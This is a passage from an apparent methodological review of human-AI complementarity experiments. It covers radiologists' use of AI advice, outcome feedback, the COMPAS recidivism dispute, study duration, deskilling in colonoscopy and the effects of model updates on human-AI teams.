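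The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' and the AI's assessments reached 0.88, so combining them could improve on the AI alone. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' answer, so the average radiologist didn't achieve even augmentation. The clinical history, however, reduced the average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%, and its benefit was about the same with or without the AI's predictions.

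The flat average conceals two opposite effects. Advice improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. Probabilities are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and the model that fitted best was

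$$\text{log-odds reported} = 0.26 \times \text{AI's evidence} + 0.88 \times \text{own log-odds}$$

An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1, so radiologists greatly underweighted the AI. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 20%, while the AI puts it at 40% because of the same shadow. Compared with 10%, the AI's figure looks like strong new evidence, so the formula moves the radiologist to 32%. If the AI noticed nothing that the radiologist had missed, the radiologist should stay at 20%.

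If radiologists only gave the AI's advice too little weight, they would lose some of its benefit but still adjust their judgment in the right direction. Accurate advice can make them worse when they count the same evidence twice, because that can shift their judgment the wrong way.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case. Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy assigned most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. For an ideal radiologist, the best policy would use AI advice much more often when a missed diagnosis would do serious harm.

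Private information therefore helped in both experiments, but only the house-price teams outperformed their AI. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different measures. The five specialists who set the correct answers had also read the clinical history. Some of the history's apparent benefit may come from readers agreeing with the specialists more often after seeing the same notes, and the AI was judged against a standard based on notes it never saw. The main findings held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

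### Which professionals?

Professionals differ in accuracy, so the human baseline depends on which ones are recruited. An experimenter who recruited radiologists from the top fifth of this sample would have found the AI less accurate than its human partners, while one who recruited from the bottom half would have found it much more accurate.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones improved. They also cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. Participants also differ in their knowledge of AI, which *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* recommends reporting separately from their knowledge of the subject.

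In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in complementarity between types of participants. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because experts and crowdworkers mostly did different tasks. Researchers give scans to radiologists and hotel reviews to crowdworkers, then pair each group with a different AI. If both groups are ten percentage points less accurate than their AI, the results could look alike even though swapping the groups would change both experiments. The effects also vary so widely that the meta-analysis could easily miss a real difference. A fair test would give experts and crowdworkers the same items, AI and instructions.

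### Incentives and proxy tasks

Participants in an experiment also have less at stake than people at work. Raees and Papangelis note that crowdworkers may put in little effort, and that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as in an email to their boss. Low stakes can therefore reduce both people's own accuracy and $D$, the team's accuracy where the AI is wrong.

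Bonuses are the usual remedy for low motivation, and Bansal and colleagues set theirs so that copying the AI would not earn the top payment. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the effects of the AI or the clinical history. Those radiologists may already have been trying hard, since the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for the hospital.

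Haduong (2025), in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, put people under time and performance pressure while they judged reviews with AI advice. The pressure sometimes improved their use of the advice but mostly worsened it. Laboratory studies usually leave out such pressure, so they may overestimate how well people will use the same advice in a busy workplace.

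Some experiments replace the decision with a proxy task, such as predicting what the AI will answer. This can show whether people understand an AI but not whether there is complementarity, because nobody measures the accuracy of the team's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that proxy tasks can give misleading evaluations of AI systems that explain their answers.

### When a lay sample is good enough

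Lay participants are the right choice when members of the public will use the system, and a reasonable one when the task needs only common sense. They also suit experiments on mechanisms, such as those testing whether private information can lead to complementarity.

Having some professionals judge the same items without AI is an inexpensive way to improve a forecast of professional use. At the rates that Agarwal and colleagues paid, ten radiologists reading 60 patients each would cost $4,500 to $7,800. Their results would show whether the lay sample got the accuracy gap roughly right, or even whether it correctly showed if the human or the AI was more accurate. They wouldn't show how professionals respond to advice, so $C$ and $D$ would still be unknown.

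People in the experiment should also have the records they would have at work, and the AI should have whatever its operator could realistically give it. When a study reports complementarity based on information only the human had, the most useful extra condition is one where the AI has it too. If the AI alone then performs as well as the human-AI team, the organisation may need to connect the AI to a data source more than it needs a person to check the answers.

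## Giving or withholding feedback after each item

After each item, an experimenter can tell participants the correct answer or withhold it. This outcome feedback can change both how well people judge alone and how well they use an AI's advice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) includes feedback in its model of teamwork. For each item, the AI recommends an action, the person decides, and a reward then shows how good the decision was. Over many rounds, the person learns from these rewards when to trust the AI, but most experiments on complementarity leave them out.

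### What participants can learn

Feedback can teach participants how accurate they and the AI are, and which kinds of item each gets wrong. Without it, people rely on weaker clues. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback judged a model by how often it agreed with them. Agreement is a misleading measure for the people who most need help. On two-option items with independent errors, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 82% of items. Someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with it on only 58%, and may conclude that the AI is poor.

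People learn slowly from feedback, however. Suppose a person is right on 70% of items and an AI on 80%, again with independent errors. Over 30 items, the typical length of these experiments, the AI will do no better than the person in more than one session in five. The ten-point gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 150 items. Learning where the AI fails takes even longer if people rely on counting, because a type of item that makes up a fifth of the total will appear only six times in 30. They can learn faster if they see a reason for the failures. Two or three misread reviews might be enough for someone to notice that an AI doesn't understand sarcasm.

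Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish between learning *from* an AI, which improves a person's own judgement, and learning *about* it, which improves how they weigh its advice. They had 288 people predict house prices, and they varied the AI's transparency and complexity, not the feedback. Transparent AIs, especially simple ones, helped people make better predictions on their own later. Black-box and more complex AIs made people less likely to discount good advice. A design that helps with one kind of learning may therefore help little with the other.

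### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Many workplaces can't provide feedback after each decision, often because outcomes take too long to appear. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) included an experiment with loans that ran for three or five years, so a loan officer might wait that long to learn that an approval was sound. Other outcomes never reach the person who made the decision, as when a judge doesn't hear what a defendant did after release.

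Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. A bank sees whether people repay the loans it grants, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose a judge releases 60 defendants, of whom 12 reoffend, and detains 40, of whom 25 would not have reoffended. The judge was right about 63 of the 100, but only the 60 releases can be checked, and 48 of those were correct, so the judge appears to be 80% accurate.

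This kind of feedback is also biased in one direction. The only errors the judge can see are releases that went wrong, which naturally teaches the judge to detain more people, and that hides more outcomes. The feedback distorts what the judge learns about an AI too. If the judge detains everyone the AI flags as dangerous, none of the AI's false alarms will be discovered. Cancer screening has nearly the opposite problem, because follow-up tests soon reveal a false alarm, while a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear.

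Experimenters can give feedback after each item by using old cases with known outcomes. Green and Chen included only defendants whom courts had released and loans that a lender had granted, so they could give complete and immediate feedback as a form of training. They acknowledge that such feedback would not be available in practice.

### Studies with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues asked whether the lack of feedback could explain the negative average effect in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that only ten of its 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback. Those ten contributed 98 of the 370 effects, nearly all from conditions with feedback on every item. Only three of the ten tracked how people's use of the AI changed over the session. None of the 74 studies randomized which participants received feedback.

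The table shows how teams compared with their better member, in the same units as the meta-analysis (Hedges' $g$).

| Effects included | Feedback | Number of effects | Average | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | -0.17 | -0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| All | Yes | 98 | +0.12 | -0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| With AI explanations | No | 148 | -0.31 | -0.48 to -0.11 | 17.14 |
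| With AI explanations | Yes | 24 | +0.30 | -0.18 to 0.48 | 4.02 |

A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if the true average differs from zero than if it is zero. A factor of 1 favors neither possibility, and 17 is strong evidence of a difference. Neither of the first two averages is credibly different from zero.

Berger and colleagues also estimated that feedback made a difference of 0.34 across all the effects, with an interval from -0.01 to 0.69. The Bayes factor was 2.36, which would raise a 50% probability that feedback matters to about 70%. Among conditions with AI explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and the Bayes factor was 21, which would raise a 50% probability to about 95%. Among conditions without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is slight evidence against a difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help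 mainly when people can use feedback to check whether the AI is reliable.

That conclusion rests on 24 effects from at most four papers, and studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The most important study with feedback is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whose three tasks account for 36 of the 98 effects with feedback. (The published counts by task add up to only 68, so its exact share is uncertain.) Besides giving feedback, Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses that discouraged copying and, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out, matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Any of these choices could have produced the complementarity they found.

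Their results also fit poorly with the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, since every participant had feedback and explanations still brought no significant improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* reanalysed the data and found that explanations did not significantly reduce either of two sources of lost accuracy: following the AI too much or too little overall, and failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

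Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such confounding by adding to their models the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 models. This is somewhat reassuring, but ten studies are too few to adjust for several factors at once. Recording whether the human or the AI performed better alone would also miss most of the effect of matching their accuracy, because matching makes the gap small whichever is better. Berger and colleagues say that their results are correlational and that causal conclusions need experiments.

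More recent studies don't settle the question. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools an almost entirely different set of studies, again found augmentation but no complementarity on average. Augmentation was greater where the AI gave explanations.

### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

Berger and colleagues argue that the literature underestimates what human-AI teams can achieve, because most experiments give people no chance to learn. They add that their own estimates may be too low, since studies usually average over the whole session, including early items judged before people had learned anything. In the three studies for which they had item-by-item data, participants came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

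The same facts support the opposite worry. If people use advice better because they learn the answer within seconds, an experiment with feedback will overestimate how well teams perform without it. Both arguments are sound, and which one matters depends on whether people in the workplace get such quick feedback.

| When the outcome becomes known | Example | Closest experimental condition |
|---|---|---|
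| Within minutes, for every item | A programmer runs new code against a set of tests | Feedback after each item |
| Months or years later | A radiologist clears a mammogram | No feedback, or a summary much later |
| Only after one of the possible decisions | A loan officer sees repayments on approved loans | Feedback on approved items only |
| Never | A judge doesn't hear what happened after a release | No feedback |

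The usual experiment without feedback is probably too pessimistic for the programmer. It is the more realistic design for the judge, for whom a study with instant feedback is probably too optimistic. Ahn and colleagues give another everyday example of fast feedback, a voice assistant whose user can tell at once whether it understood the question.

The argument by Berger and colleagues is about potential, though, and some employers could introduce feedback where none exists. For example, a court could record judges' risk estimates and later tell them how many of the defendants they rated "high risk" reoffended. A court planning this would have a good reason to look at experiments with feedback, even though its judges currently get none.

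### Experiments that randomise feedback

Ahn and colleagues ran two of the few experiments that randomised whether people with AI advice received feedback. Their 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, then saw the same couples again with an AI's forecast and could revise their estimates. The first two couples were for practice. In three of the six conditions, participants were told what each couple had decided, and in some conditions they were also given explanations of the AI's forecasts.

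To measure reliance, Ahn and colleagues used the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's forecast} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a participant starts at 40% and the AI forecasts 60%, ending at 50% gives a weight of 0.5 and ending at 60% gives a weight of 1. A participant who moves past the AI's forecast to 75% has a weight of 1.75, and one who moves away from it to 30% has a weight of -0.5.

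The table gives the effects of feedback in standard deviations of individual answers, using the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Effect of feedback | Experiment 1 (800 people) | Experiment 2 (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the weight of advice | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Reduction in error | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27) | 0.05 (-0.06 to 0.17) |

Feedback clearly made people rely more on the AI, which was more accurate than they were on average. Feedback had a smaller effect on their errors, and the reduction was statistically significant only in the first experiment. All participants saw the same AI forecasts, so any improvement in the team's accuracy was also an improvement relative to the AI. But Ahn and colleagues deliberately chose a task on which AI outperforms people, which makes complementarity harder to achieve.

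The gain was small partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Overshooting rose from 8.5% of answers to 21.3%, and contradicting the AI rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People seem to have reacted strongly to single outcomes. When following the AI had made a participant's estimate worse, they relied on it less for the next couple of estimates and made larger errors. This pattern did not appear in the group without feedback, who could not tell that the advice had hurt.

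Ahn and colleagues describe both overshooting and contradiction as harmful. Their data support this for contradiction, but when participants overshot, errors kept falling until they had moved about twice the distance to the AI's forecast. This may be because the analysis used average absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. If a couple has a 60% chance of a second date, a forecast of 60% is off by 48 points on average, while a forecast of 100% is off by only 40. Ahn and colleagues paid participants by squared error, which doesn't reward exaggeration, and had originally planned to use a different measure of performance in the analysis.

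The gain may be larger than it looks beside the figures from Berger and colleagues, because Hedges' $g$ uses the spread of people's average scores, which is smaller than the spread of single answers. Over ten items, an effect of 0.16 on single answers could correspond to as much as 0.5 on averages, if people differed from one another only by chance. The two sets of results are therefore compatible on whether feedback helps at all. They agree less on explanations, since Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback worked better alongside them. Ahn and colleagues had expected feedback to help most when the AI gave no explanation, but found no sign of that either.

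Green and Chen found even less benefit from feedback. They asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. One group worked alone, and five groups saw an AI's risk score in different forms. One of those five also got feedback after each case. All the groups that saw the score predicted reliably better than the group that worked alone, except the one that got feedback.

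This doesn't prove that feedback did harm, because one group's result can be significant and another's narrowly miss significance even when the groups don't clearly differ. A more telling result is that participants in every condition, even those given forty rounds of feedback, failed to judge their own accuracy or the AI's and did not adjust their reliance to the AI's performance.

The tasks in these experiments were hard to learn from because the outcomes of speed dates, bail decisions and loans depend heavily on chance and on facts that participants never see. If an AI puts a borrower's risk of default at 30% and the borrower then defaults, that single outcome hardly shows whether 30% was a good forecast. Feedback on a photograph of a bear is much more informative, because the answer is certain and the viewer can see what the AI got wrong. Participants in the experiment by Tejeda Lemus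 and colleagues received feedback on every distorted photograph and used the networks' advice almost perfectly. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it is uncertain how much the feedback helped.

### The dispute over predicting reoffending

Feedback can also change a result by raising the accuracy of people who work without AI. The best-known case began in 2018, when Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with little or no criminal justice experience could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to assess risk. They recruited 400 people online, who each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. They were 62%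 accurate, and COMPAS was 65% accurate.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that this set-up had made the participants look better than they were. They repeated it with 645 people, gave feedback to a randomly chosen group of them, and added cases with a lower rate of reoffending. For people with feedback, the table counts only the last 10 of their 50 predictions, when they had learned the most.

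| What people predicted | Share of defendants to whom it happened | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| A new arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces the original finding, which barely depended on feedback: feedback added two points. In the second row, it added 23 points. People without feedback predicted far too many violent crimes, although the instructions repeatedly stated how rare these were. People with feedback gradually learned to answer "no" more often.

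In two further sets of cases, Lin and colleagues also gave some participants ten extra facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. These facts hardly improved people's predictions, but they helped statistical models rank defendants by risk. In one of these sets, the half of defendants whom people rated riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, little better than chance. The half rated riskiest by an existing risk tool included 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own model included 80%. The original result therefore held for short descriptions and evenly balanced outcomes, but courts often have more detailed information and less balanced outcomes.

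Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism of feedback in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* They argued that judges and probation officers have years of experience that online participants lack, so feedback made the participants more like professionals. This is a reasonable point about officers who supervise people after release and find out who is arrested again. It is weaker for judges, who may see thousands of defendants without learning what most of them did next. Lin and colleagues also cite several studies in which risk tools predicted more accurately than judges and correctional officers, which suggests that experience on the job doesn't make professionals as accurate as the tools.

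The dispute matters in practice because, according to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have used the 2018 result to argue that statistical tools are no more accurate than lay people deciding a case. But jurors don't get feedback on 50 earlier defendants before they decide. For predicting violent crime, the 60% figure is probably the better guide to an untrained person's accuracy.

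The second row implies that feedback alone could shrink the accuracy gap from 29 points to 6, but the smaller gap would not necessarily leave more room for complementarity. Someone who learned to answer "no" every time would match COMPAS at 89%. If COMPAS also answers "no" in nearly every case, as its identical score suggests, the two would be wrong about nearly all the same defendants, and neither could correct the other.

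### Choosing the feedback

An experiment meant to predict how well staff will perform with an AI should give participants the feedback that staff would get, with the same delays and gaps. If loan officers see outcomes only for approved loans, participants should too. If results come back in batches, the experimenter can show a summary after each block of items, as Yin and colleagues did after 20 speed dates. A short session can't include delays of months, so the closest substitute is to give no feedback.

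In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), participants first made predictions with feedback on both their own answers and the machine's. In a second part, they could earn a bonus but received no feedback. Scores from the second part show whether people can still apply what they learned without feedback. This design suits situations like that of some employers, who train staff on old cases before they start work.

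Randomising feedback is the better choice when the designer doesn't know what feedback staff will receive, or when an employer is deciding whether to pay for a system that reports outcomes. If the AI is more accurate than people whether or not they get feedback, two groups working with the AI are enough to test complementarity. One group gets feedback and the other doesn't, and each must be more accurate than the AI alone to show complementarity.

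Measuring augmentation takes four groups, because people with AI advice and people working alone both need to be tested with and without feedback. Suppose people with both AI advice and feedback scored 85% on the violent-crime predictions. The AI would seem to have added 25 points if they were compared with unaided people who had no feedback, but only two points if they were compared with unaided people who also had feedback.

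## Deciding how long the study runs

Participants in a typical complementarity experiment judge about 30 items in one session, without practice. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, 332 of the 370 effects came from single-session studies, and all 370 came from laboratory or online settings. A radiologist may read 30 scans in a morning, so these experiments resemble a user's first day with an AI they may use for years.

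Several things can change after that first day, and they bias a short study in different directions.

| What changes with use | What happens to accuracy | How a short study misleads |
|---|---|---|
| People learn when to trust the AI | The team improves | Understates complementarity |
| People get better at the task itself | The human alone improves | Usually overstates the benefit over the human alone |
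| Novelty wears off | People put less effort into checking advice | Overstates what the team achieves |
| Complacency grows | The team corrects fewer AI errors | Overstates complementarity |
| Unaided skill declines | The human alone gets worse, and perhaps the team too | Often understates the later benefit over the human alone |
| The model changes | The AI changes at once and people adapt later | Can err in either direction |

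People may learn when to trust an AI within a few dozen items, but they may take months to lose skills. A study of any one length will therefore capture some of these changes and miss others.

### A learning curve that hides complementarity

Suppose people working alone are right on 80% of items and an AI on 85%. A team starts at the human's level and improves towards 90% as people learn which of the AI's answers to doubt. If the time constant is 40 items, the remaining distance to 90% shrinks by about 63% every 40 items, and the team's accuracy after $n$ items is

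$$T(n) = 0.90 - 0.10\,e^{-n/40}$$

The average over the first $N$ items is

$$\bar{T}(N) = 0.90 - 0.10 \times \frac{40}{N}\left(1 - e^{-N/40}\right)$$

The average over 30 items is 0.83, two points below the AI, so the experiment shows no complementarity. Over 400 items, the average is 0.89, four points above the AI, and the experiment does show complementarity. Splitting the 400 items into blocks shows how the average changed over the course of the study.

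| Items | Team accuracy | Against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 83.0% | -2.0 points |
| 31 to 60 | 86.7% | +1.7 points |
| 61 to 100 | 88.6% | +3.6 points |
| 101 to 400 | 89.9% | +4.9 points |

The team overtakes the AI at about item 28, just before the short experiment ends. An experiment that reports only one overall average would need 64 items to show the team ahead, because the early items pull the average down. Recruiting more people doesn't help. With 100 participants judging 30 items each, the average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points if the judgements were independent. The two-point shortfall would then be statistically significant, even though the team beats the AI in the next block.

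Which block matters depends on who will use the AI. Someone who asks an AI about a tenancy agreement twice a year may never get more practice than the first few items provide, so the short experiment is the better guide. For hospital staff, the last block is more relevant. The curve could also level off below the AI's accuracy, and then a longer study would only confirm the short one's result.

### Trust over repeated use

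Studies of repeated use suggest that people adjust slowly, and not always in the right direction. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues asked people to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases, with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy. People trusted the accurate model more, and their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases. Their reliance on advice did not decline over the same period.

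*The Confidence Equation* (*Journal of Management Studies*) describes an experiment in which people estimated credit over three sessions and 30 rounds. Overall accuracy improved, and people's initial estimates moved closer to the AI's. The second change could eventually reduce complementarity, because people who come to judge cases as the AI does will tend to make the same mistakes, leaving less to gain from combining their judgments with the AI's. It also affects designs that use people's first answers as the human-alone baseline, because those answers then include what people have learned from the AI.

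A study can span several sessions and still give participants little experience with the AI. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people over three sessions in a week. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and could ask an AI for help. The AI's advice was right in some sessions and wrong in others, depending on the group. Trust changed slowly between sessions, and the first session strongly influenced it. People whose first session went badly regained trust if the later advice was consistently accurate. But each person completed only six searches all week, far fewer than the items in an ordinary 15-minute experiment.

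Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, during which the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, early experiences could lead people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while. People also became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it.

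Tolerance of the AI's mistakes helps if people would otherwise abandon a good AI after one error, but does harm if they stop checking its answers. Suppose that after long practice, the team in the worked example is right on 97% of the items the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, which gives the team's 90% accuracy. If growing complacency cuts the 50% to 17%, team accuracy falls to 85%, no better than the AI alone. Even a study of 400 items would miss this drop if complacency took more than 400 items to develop.

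Interventions designed to prevent complacency can wear off too. Some systems ask people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or to answer questions about its reasoning. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such prompts in single sessions, and warns that people may learn to respond to them without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated warnings. If so, a benefit measured in a 30-item experiment could vanish within weeks. Trust could also stay stable while people lose the ability to reason without AI, and de Jong points out that the longer studies focus on whether people rely on AI appropriately rather than whether they keep that ability.

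### When people get better at the task

*Human-AI Complementarity* shows how practice can change the value of the same assistance. Its fact-checking experiments ran in several waves with raters from the same pool. Unaided raters were right on 75.1% of items in the first wave and 82.7% by the third. The AI alone scored 87.7%, so its lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0.

Showing raters only the AI's evidence helped in the second wave but brought no significant improvement in the third. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now cut the odds of a correct answer by about 27%. Experimenters who stopped after the second wave would have recommended the evidence display, with no sign that its benefit might be temporary.

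Complementarity remained in another form. When the AI decided the items on which it was confident and a majority vote of unaided raters decided the rest, the combination scored 90.3% in the third wave, still higher than the AI alone.

Practice may not explain the whole 7.6-point rise in unaided accuracy. The waves drew on the same pool of raters but did not follow a fixed group, and those who kept returning may have been better or more motivated than those who left. Comparisons within the third wave are more reliable because people worked with and without assistance during the same period.

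### When unaided skill declines

A human baseline that falls over time creates the opposite problem. Suppose the team from the learning example has reached 90% and stays there, while people's accuracy without the AI declines over a year.

| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| AI alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Team | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Team against the human alone | +10 points | +14 points | +18 points |
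| Team against the AI | +5 points | +5 points | +5 points |

The measured benefit over the human alone nearly doubles, although the team gets no better. Complementarity stays the same here only because the AI is the better member throughout. If the human starts ahead, the human's skill loss can create complementarity even if the team doesn't improve. For example, if the human scores 88% alone, the AI 85% and the team 87%, the team is one point behind the human, its better member. If the human's unaided accuracy then falls to 84%, the AI becomes the better member, and the same team is two points ahead of it.

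In practice the team would probably get worse too, because people who can no longer do the task well are less able to catch the AI's errors. Complementarity could then shrink while the team's benefit over the human alone still appeared to grow.

The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies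 they performed without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Science Media Centre (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that workload may have caused the fall, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Sánchez names seasonal variation as another possible cause.

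*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

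| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. The less experienced group's apparent gain of four points almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists, because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the result is better evidence against a large lasting loss than against a moderate one.

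Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Or the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with the AI than without it, may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either. All the endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, and for the less experienced group the last phase fell, on average, about two years after their first colonoscopy in the study. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

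Two further observational studies found no sign of harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. Six people are too few to be conclusive, and learning with AI from the start may differ from adopting it after 20 years of practice.

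None of the four studies randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI. Together they make a loss of unaided skill plausible in some settings, but they don't show how common it is or how long it lasts.

Skill loss could also distort randomised trials that measure the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 such trials, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients comparable, but the same endoscopists may treat both. If using AI has made them worse at finding adenomas without it, part of the eight-point difference comes from that decline. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility, but Zhou says it is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had already used AI.

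### When the model changes

Learning an AI's weaknesses helps people only while those weaknesses stay the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor whose AI is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy to 98%, but its remaining errors fall on elderly patients, and the doctor no longer checks its predictions for them.

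The paper tested this problem with a game of 150 rounds. In each round, an AI labeled an object as defective or not. A player who accepted the label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. A player could instead compute the answer, which was always right but earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

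After 75 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. One group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, an AI that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. Another group received an incompatible update, after which the AI began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The compatible update raised the team's score, but the incompatible one left the team worse off than with no update, because players had to relearn the AI's weaknesses.

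An update that improves the AI can still make the team earn less. Before the update, accepting every answer earned nothing on average ($0.80 \times 4 - 0.20 \times 16 = 0$), and so did computing every answer. A player who had learned the AI's weak spot could accept the other 80% of answers and earn 3.2 cents a round. Suppose all the updated AI's errors fall outside the old weak spot, and the player doesn't notice and keeps playing the same way. In every 100 rounds, the player accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns an average of 0.2 cents a round. Accepting everything would now earn 1.0 cent a round, so the team, which used to do better than either member alone, now does worse than the AI alone.

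Ordinary retraining can cause such disruption. The same paper trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000. The new models performed better overall, but they made errors on between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had predicted correctly. Models trained on only 200 examples are crude, so updates to a mature system may be less disruptive. Penalising new errors during training made the updates more compatible, at first with little loss of performance.

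People who work with an AI for years notice such changes. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts about a planning system that some had used since its introduction. The experts came to trust it despite its flaws, but frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust and made the system harder to understand. They also overrode some correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, which would count as mistakes in a study that scored only accuracy. The interviews can't show how much the updates changed performance, but they suggest that the problem in the game also occurs at work.

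### Planning a longer study

Adding practice items is the easiest way to improve a short experiment. In the learning example, 60 practice items followed by 30 scored ones would raise the measured team accuracy from 83% to 88%. The 88% is a fair forecast only if staff will get similar practice, so the experimenter should also report the results on the practice items.

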